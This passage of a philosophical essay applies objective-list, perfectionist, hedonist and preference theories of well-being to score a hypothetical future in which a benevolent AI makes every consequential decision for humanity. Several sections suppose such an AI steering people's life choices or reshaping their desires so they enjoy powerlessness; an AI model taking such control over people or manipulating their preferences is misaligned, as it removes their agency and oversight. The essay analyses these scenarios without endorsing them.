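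A more general reply is that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and also forbid all interference in their lives. A philosopher can hold both views, but a planner who simply maximises a score has no separate rule against interference, so nothing protects whatever the list leaves out.

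### Counting a loss twice and choosing the list late

Jones's constant ū already includes whatever value friendship, knowledge and autonomy have for people today, so a scorer who adds points for the goods that survive would count them twice. The list should be used only to identify which losses to subtract. Health needs particular care because longer lives already raise the total by adding years.

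Someone working from Parfit's essay might also count a loss of liberty twice, subtracting once for the missing autonomy and again because being deprived of liberty is bad. In Rice's *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, failed projects and false beliefs may prevent people from having certain goods, but they don't directly make a life worse. If we treat lost liberty the same way, the harm is the missing autonomy, and one subtraction is enough. It would be a similar mistake to lower Marta's score for losing autonomy and then lower it again by rating her boats as lesser achievements because she didn't choose to build them.

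The number of headings can distort the result too. If autonomy is one of five equally weighted goods, it has a fifth of the total weight. If the scorer splits it into liberty, self-direction and political participation, and weights all seven headings equally, its share rises to three-sevenths, although nobody's life has changed.

These choices are easy to abuse because respectable lists support either answer. An economist who likes the test case can use Fletcher's list and subtract almost nothing, while one who dislikes it can use Hooker's. A scorer can guard against this by settling the list, the definition of autonomy and the headings before looking at any totals, then publishing the score with and without autonomy. A scorer who publishes only one score has to justify including or omitting autonomy, and Fletcher's lack of space isn't a reason to omit it.

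## Applying a perfectionist standard

An economist who is unsure whether autonomy belongs on the list could apply a perfectionist standard. Perfectionists hold that knowledge and achievement are good because they exercise capacities central to human nature. If running one's own life also exercises such capacities, people in the test case lose something by giving it up, however content they are.

### From Aristotle's function argument to Hurka

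Aristotle looked for the good of a thing in its function, or characteristic activity. A flute player's function is to play the flute, and a good one plays it well. Human beings characteristically exercise reason, so Aristotle concluded that the human good is to reason well, which for him meant living by the virtues. One objection, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this confuses being a good human being with having a good life. Someone can agree that a virtuous woman is an excellent human being and still doubt that virtue is good for her.

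Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is the best-known modern version of the theory. Hurka picks out the properties a being must have to be human, then drops any that lifeless things could share, such as taking up space. As Gilabert notes in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, this leaves the physical capacities of a living body, theoretical rationality and practical rationality. People exercise theoretical rationality when they form justified beliefs, and practical rationality when they form aims and carry them out. Hurka doesn't assume that people perfect themselves by acting morally.

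The test case leaves the first two capacities largely intact, because people are healthy and could have excellent teachers. But it limits practical rationality, because if an AI makes every consequential decision, people can form and carry out only aims that the AI treats as unimportant or that happen to match its own.

### Measuring how far a plan reaches

Perfectionists need a way to compare degrees of development, since even tying a shoelace achieves an aim. In lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) ranked achievements by their generality. A goal is more general if it covers more people, places and times, and also if the person achieves more subsidiary goals as a means to it. He therefore sees value in having a goal for one's whole life, in carrying on a tradition for later generations, and in working with others towards a common end. This ranking may also explain why Aristotle took politics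 as the model of an active life, since political leaders pursue goals that include many people.

Hurka argues that each increase in extent must add less value than the last, with a limit on the total, because otherwise knowing one scientific law would be worth implausibly more than knowing a particular fact. If goals work the same way, a president's achievements aren't thousands of times better than a mayor's. Losing collective control would then harm the average person little, as before, but a citizen who helps to reform her country's schools would lose a far-reaching goal.

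*Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers by Hurka and Tasioulas, includes Hurka's simple model for measuring the second part of generality. Suppose Ines wants to found a boatyard that will outlive her. She has to design a good hull and train an apprentice, and each of those takes two smaller steps. Every goal she achieves counts for one unit, plus one for each goal below it that she achieved as a means. The four small steps are worth 1 each, the two middle goals 3 each and the boatyard 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected achievements would be worth only 7.

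If an AI takes over one of the four small steps, Ines's total falls from 17 to 14. If it takes over the decision about the boatyard and leaves her with two unconnected projects, the total falls to 10. The numbers are only an illustration, but they give perfectionists a reason to care more about control over the course of a life than over meals and films.

It matters less who chose the goal. Marta, whom an AI steered into boatbuilding, would also score 17 if she adopted the same plan as Ines and carried it out with the same skill. A perfectionist can add something for choosing a life, because that choice exercises practical rationality, but it is one such exercise among many. In his encyclopedia article *Perfectionism* (2021), Hurka mentions autonomy only as a good that some versions of the theory may include. The principle therefore explains why far-reaching plans are good but doesn't fully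 settle whether autonomy belongs on the list.

### Whether perfection is good for the person

Hurka would object to using his theory as a theory of well-being. In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'* (2021), he argues that "good for" adds nothing to "good". A hedonist might say that people should promote what is good, that only what is good for individuals is good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. Hurka points out that she could leave out "good for individuals" and say that only pleasure is good. On his view, developing one's capacities makes a life better in the sense that the world contains more of value, and there is no further question about whether it benefits the person.

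Richard Kraut, by contrast, rejects the idea of what is simply good and keeps "good for". In his 2007 book, he identifies what is good for a living thing with flourishing, the full development of its capacities, but adds that nothing is good for a person in itself unless she enjoys it.

The disagreement affects where a loss of perfection would go in the score. Jones's flow utility reflects what people's lives are worth to them. On Kraut's view, lost flourishing lowers that value, so it belongs in the control loss d. If perfection is good without being good for anyone, the loss needs a separate term, as does the wrong of placing humanity under a master. *Well-Being and Virtue*, a critique of Aristotelian perfectionism, attributes much of the theory's appeal to confusing well-being with the good life. Someone might admire a driven composer's life more than a cheerful postman's and still think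 the postman was better off.

The problem is harder when people hate exercising a capacity. A gifted administrator who has always loathed making decisions might be delighted when an AI takes them over. Hurka can say that her life contains less perfection, but it is hard to believe that she is worse off. Kraut can say that she loses nothing, because she never enjoyed that part of her life. But if exercising a capacity is good only when it is enjoyed, a population that doesn't enjoy governing itself also loses nothing when it stops.

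Kraut has since moved further towards a mental-state theory. In *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017), he argues that only experiences are good for people, although pleasure is just one part of a good experience. He imagines a three-year-old who uses the experience machine to taste chocolate cake all day. He thinks this is a poor choice because the experience is so narrow, and that eating real cake all day would be just as bad. He still believes that the best experiences require mature cognitive, emotional and social powers. This gives him a reason to worry about people in the test case who never develop those powers, but not about people with rich inner lives who only lack control over events.

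### Effort that nobody needs

The philosopher Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) describes more exactly what people might lose. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a result. A process is difficult if it takes intense effort, and more difficult if the effort lasts longer. As von Kriegstein explains in *Perfection and Success* (2024), Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise two characteristically human capacities, practical rationality and the will.

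A researcher in the test case wants to cure a disease that an AI has already cured. She can ask the AI to hide the answer and spend ten years working it out. The process is difficult and her skill causes her to find the cure, so by this standard it is an achievement. But she can't cure the first patients, because they have already recovered.

It could also weaken the link between skill and success by giving her a hint whenever she got stuck, so that her skill explained little of how she reached the answer. Because people in the test case are not deceived, she would know about the hints and could ask it to stop.

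How much effort a task takes depends on the person, so the AI's abilities don't diminish human achievements. Someone with no ear for music may work as hard to learn a lullaby as a professional does to learn a concerto. Hurka, as Moore (2024) reports in *Event Summary*, prefers generality to difficulty because generality doesn't depend on a person's ability. The lullaby would count for little on his measure. A comfortable future therefore does better on Bradford's account, under which almost everyone can find something hard enough to be worth doing.

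Both theories have a gap that bears on control. Von Kriegstein argues that exercising a capacity doesn't guarantee success, so perfectionists can't explain why success is better than failure. Suppose two committees each spend a year designing a harbour with equal skill. Builders follow one design, while the AI discards the other and builds its own. Both committees used their practical rationality and will to the same degree. If only exercising capacities matters, the second committee lost nothing when its design was discarded, and people without control are always in that committee's position.

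Perfectionists could accept this, but then they can't say what is bad about having no effect on the world. They could instead count success separately, as Hurka's model does. A failed goal drops out of his total, so if Ines did everything well and the boatyard burned down, she would score 10, not 17. His reason is that achievement makes the world match a person's mind, just as knowledge makes the mind match the world. That match is a plausible thing to value, but it goes beyond developing human capacities, so a perfectionist who wants to count the loss of control in full has to add a good that the theory doesn't supply.

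### Games, art and learning

The most serious reply in favour of the comfortable future is that people don't need power to develop their capacities. They can play the violin, study mathematics and climb mountains. The philosopher Bernard Suits went further in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a defence of the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. He argued that people in a utopia that already met all their needs would mainly play games, and he thought playing games was the highest good.

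Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole but accepts rules that forbid the easiest way of doing it, because those rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he could. One character in Suits's utopia could order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry because that takes more skill.

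Hurka defends the value of games on two grounds, though he doesn't think they are the highest good. Good games are difficult in ways that exercise practical rationality, because they involve long chains of means and ends, varied skills and precision. And people who play for the love of it choose the difficulty for its own sake, which he counts as a further good. An AI could not supply this second good by making everyone harvest by hand, because people have to accept the obstacles willingly.

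Other accounts of games are at least as favourable to the comfortable future, because the goods they describe don't depend on who governs the world. Hurka discusses C. Thi Nguyen, who emphasises the aesthetic experience of one's own agency, such as feeling the grace of a well-judged move. *Games and the Good Life* attributes to John Tasioulas the view that play itself is good and gives achievement in games its point.

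Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world in which technology makes even many leisure activities unnecessary. People have little practical reason to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if an implant can supply the knowledge. One of Bostrom's replies is that people can adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they can reach only by their own efforts. A student who refuses the implant is then like a golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole. He also mentions purposes that come from traditions and from other people's wishes, such as a grandmother's wish for a letter from her grandchild, which a machine can't write on the grandchild's behalf.

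A perfectionist standard works well for any single pursuit, but it is less clear that a whole life of such pursuits leaves nothing out. In 2006, Hurka compared winning a chess tournament with freeing a nation from oppression, supposing that both were equally complex and difficult. He thought freeing the nation was better in itself because it produced something good, and that we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. People in Suits's utopia could go through all the motions of farming or medicine, but nobody would eat or recover as a result. Even so, Hurka thought such a utopia might be better on balance than any world where people need one another's work. Similarly, a world without pain has no room for compassion for real pain, but few people would bring pain back to make room for it.

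According to Moore, Hurka held by 2024 that reaching a morally neutral goal can be as valuable an achievement as reaching a morally good one, and that the good achievement has more value overall because of its motive or its effects. This matters considerably for the test case. If chess has less value overall because it lacks good effects, those effects still exist when an AI frees the nation or cures the patient, and they benefit the same people. Only the value of acting from a good motive and succeeding would be missing.

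Chosen difficulty can therefore replace much of what consequential work contributes to perfection, but probably not all of it. Most of the rest doesn't belong in d, because automation would remove it from a self-governed future too. Governing is an exception, because citizens in that future would still make difficult decisions with real consequences, such as whether to flood a valley for a reservoir.

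One could object that if an AI would decide better, people who insist on deciding for themselves are playing another game, with everyone's lives at stake. This is fair when there is a right answer and the AI knows it. It does not fit well when people are choosing between several good ways to live together, because the result depends on what they decide to value, and the AI has no more efficient way to reach it.

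### Choosing the capacities

Perfectionism was supposed to make the choice of goods less arbitrary, but perfectionists disagree about which capacities to count. Hurka looks for essential capacities, while Bradford looks for characteristic ones and adds the will. Gilabert notes that the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green concentrated on moral, deliberative agency. The American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics opened its June 2026 founding statement, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis), by asking whether reason defines us or whether "our capacity to love" is more essential. People in the test case keep nearly everything that matters if love is the central capacity, but they lose a great deal if deliberative agency is.

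Von Kriegstein objects that perfectionists who choose capacities to produce a plausible list of goods can't then cite that list as evidence for their theory, since any theory can be adjusted until it fits. The objection doesn't affect people who accept the perfectionist principle for other reasons. But an economist who adds "self-government" to human nature because the test case seems bad has only restated that reaction.

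AI tutoring produces a more awkward result. Hurka measures knowledge the same way he measures achievement, so seven isolated facts are worth 7 units, while seven facts connected by explanations in a pyramid are worth 17. Suppose Ines starts with seven isolated facts and a plan for her whole life, which gives her 7 + 17 = 24. An AI then teaches her how the facts fit together and takes over the plan, leaving her two separate projects. She now has 17 + 10 = 27, so her perfection has risen although she has lost control over the course of her life.

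Someone who finds this unacceptable could give practical rationality more weight. Ines gained 10 units of knowledge and lost 7 of achievement, so she ends up worse off only if a unit of achievement is worth more than 10/7 (about 1.4) units of knowledge. It is not obvious that human nature justifies that weight.

The result is less damaging when the test case is compared with a self-governed future, because people there could have the same tutor and keep their plans. Ines would score 34 in that future and 27 in the test case. The tuition may outweigh the loss of control when a perfectionist compares the test case with today, but it doesn't reduce that loss.

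### An idle version and a busy one

How people spend their time therefore matters a great deal to a perfectionist. In an idle version of the test case, people eat well, watch films and never attempt anything difficult. In a busy version, they fill their days with demanding pursuits they have chosen, and the AI decides only what affects the wider world or the overall course of their lives. The table applies Hurka's model to up to seven goals per person and ignores knowledge, which could be the same in each case.

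| Future | What people achieve | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Self-governed and busy | one plan for a whole life | 17 |
| Test case, busy | two demanding but separate projects | 10 |
| Self-governed and idle | small, unconnected goals | at most 7 |
| Test case, idle | small, unconnected goals | at most 7 |

The busy version would score as high as 17 if the AI allowed people to devote their whole lives to a pursuit such as chess. They would still lose public goals, and the table does not include the extent of those goals. A perfectionist should rate this version as good but somewhat reduced. One who accepts Bradford's view that effort matters more than reach might find hardly any reduction.

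The idle version scores badly, and longer lives may not make up for it. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart claimed that an oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than any human being if it lived long enough. Kraut replies that enough of the higher human goods is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasures. Idle people still have friends and conversation, so they are far better off than oysters, but someone who accepts Kraut's reply shouldn't double an idle life's score just because it lasts twice as long.

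Perfectionists who also count pleasure might be more lenient. Hurka now holds that pleasure is a separate good. According to *Problems for Perfectionism*, this deprives the theory of its most attractive feature, a single explanation of everything good. Hurka (2019) also asks whether sufficiently intense mindless pleasures could make up for the absence of knowledge and achievement if one simply adds the goods together. If they could, even the idle version might score highly.

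As with people who give up the violin, the idle version's low score should count toward d only if having no say discourages the people in it. If it does, the right comparison is with the busy, self-governed future, and d should reflect a loss of at least 10 units out of 17.

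## Scoring the case as a hedonist

A hedonist gives the idle and busy versions of the test case the same score if people enjoy them equally, while a perfectionist scores the idle version well below the busy one. The hedonist subtracts nothing for lost control unless losing it makes people feel worse. To defend that score, hedonists have to explain why Molly, who lived in the real world, seems to have had a better life than Polly, who had the same experiences on a machine.

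### What people value and what benefits them

One explanation is that people can value something without it being good for them. *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing* (Kawall, 1999) gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The soldier does what he values most, and we admire him because he sacrifices his own well-being. If everything he valued counted towards his well-being, his act would only be prudent. A mental-state theorist can therefore accept that a stamp collector treasures the stamps themselves and still say that the hobby benefits him only through the pleasure, patience and goals it gives him.

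This is a good answer to arguments based on what people choose, but it doesn't explain the verdict on Molly and Polly, which is about how good each life was for the woman who lived it. The soldier's case doesn't favour hedonism in particular either, because an objective-list theorist can also call his death a sacrifice, since he loses decades of friendship and achievement. Kawall's distinction still matters for interpreting people's views about AI. A voter who would refuse a comfortable handover may be thinking of humanity's future, in which case her refusal isn't evidence that her own life would go worse.

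In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), a reply to critics of their hedonist ethics, De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that moral concern distorts the verdict. We can test this by imagining two hermits who each spend 40 years mapping the night sky and never show anyone the maps. The first hermit's maps are accurate, but the second's are wrong because unusual atmospheric conditions distort everything he sees, and he never finds out. Neither man's work helps anybody, yet many readers will still think the first had the better life, though perhaps by a smaller margin than in Molly's case. If so, moral concern explains only part of the verdict.

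Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, suspects that other standards interfere too. A life in a tank is unattractive and leaves human capacities unused, so it may be poor in those respects but still good for the person living it. James Griffin insisted that he would prefer reality because it would make his life better. Silverstein replies that Griffin gives no argument for this, and that people may be unable to separate these kinds of value by introspection. That is a fair worry, but someone who can't tell what benefits a person from what makes a life attractive should also be less sure that only pleasure benefits people.

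Moral concern can't explain much of the verdict on Ines and Marta, but admiration might, since many of us admire a woman who chose her own life.

### Where the attachment to reality comes from

Silverstein's main argument relies on an idea from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, that people come to want whatever has made them happy before. For example, a student takes up philosophy because she enjoys it. After some years she wants to study it for its own sake, and would carry on for a while even if she stopped enjoying it. In the same way, people repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they become attached to reality. That attachment leads them to refuse even a machine on which deception would never hurt them.

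He concludes that our intuitions are a poor guide to the machine, because they developed in a world where losing touch with reality hurts, and in the machine it doesn't. He also concludes, more ambitiously, that all our desires point back to happiness because happiness is the only thing that is good for us in itself.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people are motivated only by pleasure, and that people who refuse the machine are counterexamples to this view. The objection seems to misread Silverstein. On his account, happiness shapes desires that then aim at other things, sometimes at the expense of happiness, so he would expect people to refuse. He adds that his argument works even if happiness isn't the only source of desires.

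The ambitious conclusion has a more serious problem, because where a desire comes from doesn't determine what is valuable about its object. A girl may first like her grandfather because he brings her sweets, but when she loves him 20 years later, the sweets aren't the only good thing about having him in her life. Silverstein claims that only hedonism can explain why our desires trace back to happiness. But an objective-list theorist can say that people tend to enjoy friendship and knowledge because these are good for them, so wanting what they have enjoyed usually leads them to good things.

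The modest conclusion is more convincing, and it applies to control as well as reality, since losing control has also usually led to suffering. But pleasure has an evolutionary origin too. Sugar tastes good because sweet food helped our ancestors survive, and hedonists don't conclude that the pleasure of eating it is worthless.

Crisp (2003), in a workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, tries to separate the two cases. He suggests that people came to value accomplishment because hunter-gatherer groups rewarded successful members with food and status. It seems to him that pleasure depends less on other people's opinions, since all human beings have sought it. But that comparison gives little reason to doubt the value of friendship, which people also seek nearly everywhere.

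Crisp's better argument uses the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it. A tennis player who keeps checking whether she is having fun can't become absorbed in the match. If people enjoy life more when they believe that truth and friendship matter in themselves, hedonism gives them a reason to believe it. They would then have anti-hedonist intuitions even if hedonism were true, so those intuitions are weak evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this argument the strongest line for hedonists to take, and Hewitt argues similarly in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*

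How weak this evidence is depends on how likely people would be to have those intuitions if hedonism were true. Suppose 90 per cent of people would rate Molly's life higher if hedonism were false, and 80 per cent if it were true. Learning that someone rates it higher should then hardly change our minds about hedonism. But the paradox may not justify a figure as high as 80 per cent. The tennis player has to care about winning during the match, but when she reflects calmly the next day, she doesn't have to believe that a real victory is better for a person than an imagined one that feels the same.

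In the test case, the argument also has the awkward consequence that people should stop caring about making important decisions once an AI makes them all. Under hedonism, valuing control for its own sake is good only while it makes people happier, and by then it makes them unhappy without any benefit.

Crisp also finds it unclear why, if earlier causes determine everything we do, a person on the machine should be less autonomous than one outside it. But determinism doesn't remove the difference between the boatbuilders, because Ines would still have lived differently if she had chosen differently, and Marta would not.

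### Adjusting pleasures for truth or desert

The philosopher Fred Feldman proposed a version of hedonism that agrees with the usual verdict. In his 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life*, he treats pleasure as an attitude, such as being pleased that one has written a novel. On some versions of his theory, a pleasure is worth more if what the person is pleased about is true, or if it deserves to please her. Suppose Molly and Polly each get 10 units of pleasure from believing they have written a great novel, but only Molly's belief is true. If false pleasures count for a tenth, Molly gets 10 points and Polly gets 1.

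This can't be a mental-state theory, because it gives different scores to two lives that feel the same. Berkovski argues in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism* that Feldman's change makes hedonism indistinguishable from anti-hedonism. A review of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also finds that the adjustments abandon hedonism's guiding idea. Both objections seem right about Polly, but Feldman's theory still differs from an objective list in other cases. For example, it gives the poet Samantha no credit for an excellent poem if she takes no pleasure in it.

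Adjusting for truth doesn't change the score in the test case, because nobody there is wrong about who is in charge. Adjusting for desert could lower it if being ruled by an AI doesn't deserve to please anyone, but the discount would apply only to people's pleasure in being ruled, not to their pleasure in dinner with friends. A scorer would also have to decide whether control matters before knowing which pleasures to discount, even though they were using the theory to answer that question.

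### What a hedonist would measure

For an ordinary hedonist, a year of life is worth the pleasure it contains minus the pain. The control loss d is then the net pleasure of the self-governed future minus that of the test case. It could be negative if people are relieved to stop making decisions. Someone who felt nothing would score zero, the same as someone who is dead.

Crisp thinks hedonists should measure well-being by repeatedly asking people how they feel at that moment, because what counts is how enjoyable an experience is while it lasts. He admits that repeated questions can irritate people or interrupt the activities they are enjoying. Researchers more often ask how satisfied people are with their lives overall, but Crisp doubts that satisfaction is good for anyone unless it is itself a pleasant feeling.

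He also argues that hedonists can rank some pleasures far above others. A reader who enjoys the wit and the characters in *Pride and Prejudice* may think that no amount of cold lemonade could make up for losing them. If people enjoy demanding pursuits in this way, hedonists have a reason to prefer the busy version of the test case. But if no amount of lemonade is enough, a scorer can't just multiply each pleasure by how long it lasts and add them up.

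### Evidence from people who live without work

Nobody has yet lived under a benevolent AI ruler, so hedonists have to use other cases to estimate how it would affect people's feelings. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, collects studies of people who don't work, don't need to, or depend on someone else for money.

| Group | Main findings |
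|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Life satisfaction and mental health fall, but average daily mood is about the same as for people with jobs |
| Retirees | Over 90% are satisfied with their lives in large US surveys |
| Lottery winners | 85–89% keep working |
| Financially dependent spouses | Women without their own income find it harder to leave unhappy marriages |

The findings on unemployment show that the measured harm of job loss depends heavily on the choice of measure. An economist who uses life satisfaction would count a large harm, while a strict hedonist would look at daily mood and might count almost none, because many people don't enjoy working and the unemployed have more time for leisure. But job loss also causes depression, which feels terrible, so this explanation must be incomplete. The extra leisure may offset the depression in the average, or surveys of daily mood may miss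 the people who are worst affected.

Job loss can also shorten lives. In a Danish study of plant closures, the death rate of workers who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost them and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. Shorter lives lower a hedonist's total, but this loss doesn't belong in d because people in the test case are healthy.

Retirees don't work either, and most do well. In one study, about 70 per cent changed little when they retired, 25 per cent felt worse and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved steadily. (The sample included only people who survived about eight years of retirement, so it may have missed some of the worst outcomes.)

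Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference between retirees and the unemployed. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they had to stop working, and these retirees have worse physical and mental well-being than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for health and income. Similarly, one study of mothers found that those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked for the money and would rather have been at home.

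Social expectations are another part of the explanation. Unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially retired, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed the early retirement age. Reaching these ages gave people a socially acceptable reason not to work, but no more control over their lives. Unemployment also hurts less when a person's partner or many people in the region are out of work. In the test case nobody governs, so nobody has to feel ashamed of not governing.

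Lottery winners keep working even after large wins. Average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 in a Swedish study to $7.2 million in an American one. A hedonist can't conclude that working makes these people happier, because people also choose things that don't make them happier. How they used the money is more relevant to control. Some Swedish winners used it to gain more say over their own time, either by taking unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time or by cutting their hours.

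Financially dependent spouses come closest to the position of people in the test case. The risks of dependence appear mainly when the arrangement breaks down. After a divorce past 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, but people in the test case stay rich and don't face these losses. Dependence can also feel bad while the money keeps coming. Married men who depend entirely on their wives' incomes report more psychological discomfort than men who earn about half of the couple's income. Some of that discomfort may come from expectations about husbands, so it could be smaller where everyone is equally dependent.

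All this evidence is indirect, because losing a job is not the same as losing control. Retirees can still move house, vote or go back to work. The findings about voluntary exit also concern how people came to stop working, so they are more relevant to the first generation under an AI than to people born later, who wouldn't experience the handover. The first generation would probably feel better about the handover if they chose it than if someone imposed it on them.

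The most plausible hedonist estimate is therefore a loss that starts high and shrinks. Suppose losing control lowers someone's flow utility by half a unit a year for ten years, and by nothing for the remaining 90 years of her life. Her average loss over those 100 years is 0.05 units a year, and someone born after the handover might lose nothing. The loss would last longer if people never got used to their situation. Unemployment gives some reason to expect this, because its effects on well-being get worse the longer it lasts.

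An AI could also reduce the loss by helping people find other things to do. Chan and colleagues report that older adults benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week. They conclude that if AI replaces work, people will need continuing agency as well as money to protect their well-being. A hedonist can accept this as a prediction about how people will feel, but would drop the demand for agency if people felt just as good without it.

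### If powerlessness felt good

If an AI made people enjoy being powerless as much as governing themselves, the hedonist's control loss would be zero, and if they enjoyed it more, the loss would be negative. The AI could raise the score further by moving everyone into experience machines, if the machines felt better than the real world and people lived just as long. A world of experience machines could therefore score higher than any future in which people govern themselves.

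Crisp considers a similar case. A soul in heaven can choose either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the mildly pleasant life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. An angel then offers to change the soul's desires so that it strongly wants the oyster's experiences. Crisp says hedonists have to "bite the bullet" and accept that the oyster's life could then be better for the soul, though not that it would be better for us as we are now.

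How an AI could exploit this depends on what enjoyment is. In the draft, Crisp defines it as having an experience that you want, while you are having it, because of how it feels. On that definition, an AI could raise the score by making people want their existing experiences more strongly. The published version, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2006), also discusses a theory on which enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". On that theory, the AI would have to change the feeling itself.

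Some philosophers accept these results. Silverstein thinks it is fortunate that people want to stay in touch with reality, but he also thinks "our lives would be better for us if we connected" to the machine. He quotes D. W. Haslett, who asked how something that could never affect our experiences could make us worse off. Others argue that we know the value of pleasure directly by feeling it, and have no such access to the value of anything else. Supporters of this argument use it to defend both objective values and the claim that only pleasure and pain matter, according to *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, a forum essay that rejects the argument. Crisp asks readers to imagine someone who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that such a life has any value for her.

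Critics treat the same results as a refutation of hedonism. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes the person in the machine as a victim whose life is not ideal, and concludes that hedonism is false. Haslett's question won't persuade such critics, because they deny that a harm has to affect experience. Crisp's joyless novelist may show that nothing benefits us without pleasure, but it doesn't follow that pleasure is enough.

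The judgement that Molly had a better life than Polly remains evidence against hedonism, though hedonists' replies make that evidence weaker than many philosophers once thought. It is hard to be confident on either side. A hedonist about well-being also needn't prefer the world of machines. Crisp points out that such a hedonist can recognise moral values other than pleasure, so the wrong of ruling over people could still count against that world. Hedonistic utilitarians, who judge actions only by the pleasure and pain they produce, can't appeal to such a wrong. They have a reason to stay outside while other people need help, but that reason disappears once an AI looks after everyone's machine.

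### Why hedonists should reject consumption too

Even if hedonists give the test case a high score, they have no reason to keep consumption as the measure of welfare. As *The Philosophy of Well-Being* explains, they regard money as good only as a means to pleasure or to avoiding pain. They therefore see no value in a rise in income that doesn't change how anyone feels or how long anyone lives.

Research on work shows that feelings and income sometimes change separately. Unemployment harms people more than their lost income would explain, and many retirees stay satisfied on less money. Unemployed Germans who retired became more satisfied, though their income hardly changed. Some of these findings concern life satisfaction, but a strict hedonist would want reports of how people feel at the time.

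The flow utility of 6.98 therefore isn't a hedonist score. If being 55 times richer hardly improves people's moods, a year in the test case may be worth little more to a hedonist than a year today. The year may be worth much more if an AI can cure depression and chronic pain, and the ceiling of 7 wouldn't apply because it limits only what people gain from consumption.

Jones's constant has the same problem. It reflects what people will give up to stay alive, and they can want to stay alive for reasons other than pleasure, such as seeing a grandchild grow up or finishing a book. The constant is therefore much closer to a measure of preference satisfaction than to a measure of pleasure.

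## Scoring the case by preference satisfaction

Jones's way of valuing a year of life fits the view that people are well off when they get what they want. As Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness and used people's desires only to measure it in money. Later economists dropped his claim about consciousness but still assessed welfare by people's desires. By 1977 John Harsanyi was calling a person's own wants and preferences "the ultimate criterion" of what is good for him.

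Preference theorists reply that a person who wants to write a novel only seems to write one on the experience machine, so they don't get what they want. Most people presumably also want a say in how they live. They don't have one in the test case, so they are worse off, and a scorer can conclude this without a list of goods or a theory of human nature. The control loss d would depend on how strongly they want a say.

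The reply assumes that people want control for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. If she cancels her trip, the snow does her no good. Preference theorists therefore usually count only what people want for its own sake. A survey of how much people want control would have to leave out cases where they want a vote only as protection against bad rulers.

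### Which preferences to count

The simplest version of the theory counts people's actual preferences, weighted by their strength. On this version, Marta loses nothing because she doesn't mind that an AI chose her life, while a neighbour who hates being steered loses a lot.

Actual preferences can rest on mistakes. Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual remedy is to count informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the facts except facts about value. In the test case, this could change d in either direction. Some people may want control because they overrate their own decisions, and would stop wanting it once they saw how much better the AI decides. Others may never have thought about what they would be giving up, and might want control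 more if they did.

Heathwood prefers to count all of a person's actual preferences. If someone wants to eat a pie that will make him sick, eating it is good in itself for him, but it frustrates many of his later wishes, such as the wish not to feel sick. A wish for control could likewise count in full, even if people would use their control badly, as long as the scorer also counts the results.

A third version counts only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit compares fifty wonderful years with an endless life that is barely worth living. If we add up fulfilled wishes, the small daily pleasures of the endless life eventually outweigh everything in the fifty years. Parfit would prefer the fifty years, and doesn't believe the endless life would be better. In a future where people live twice as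 long and can have whatever they like for dinner, each extra day likewise adds fulfilled wishes to the total, even if people would rather have had a shorter life of their own making.

The whole-life version is close to what life-satisfaction surveys measure, since a natural way to answer them is to compare the life you have with the life you want. A scorer could therefore use these surveys in the test case. But people can give a higher answer because they have lowered their standards. Heathwood also points out that some people never form preferences about their lives as a whole, and their lives can still go well or badly.

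### People who want to plug in

About one student in six accepted Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey. If some of them care only about how their lives feel, a preference theorist must say that the machine would be best for them. Bramble thinks this is a serious problem. When we meet people who would happily plug in, he says, we tend to feel that they are making a mistake, and not just about their own preferences. He doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, yet he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person.

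Nozick wrote in 1989 that connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters. Bramble concludes that the experience machine may be an objection to hedonism and desire theories taken together.

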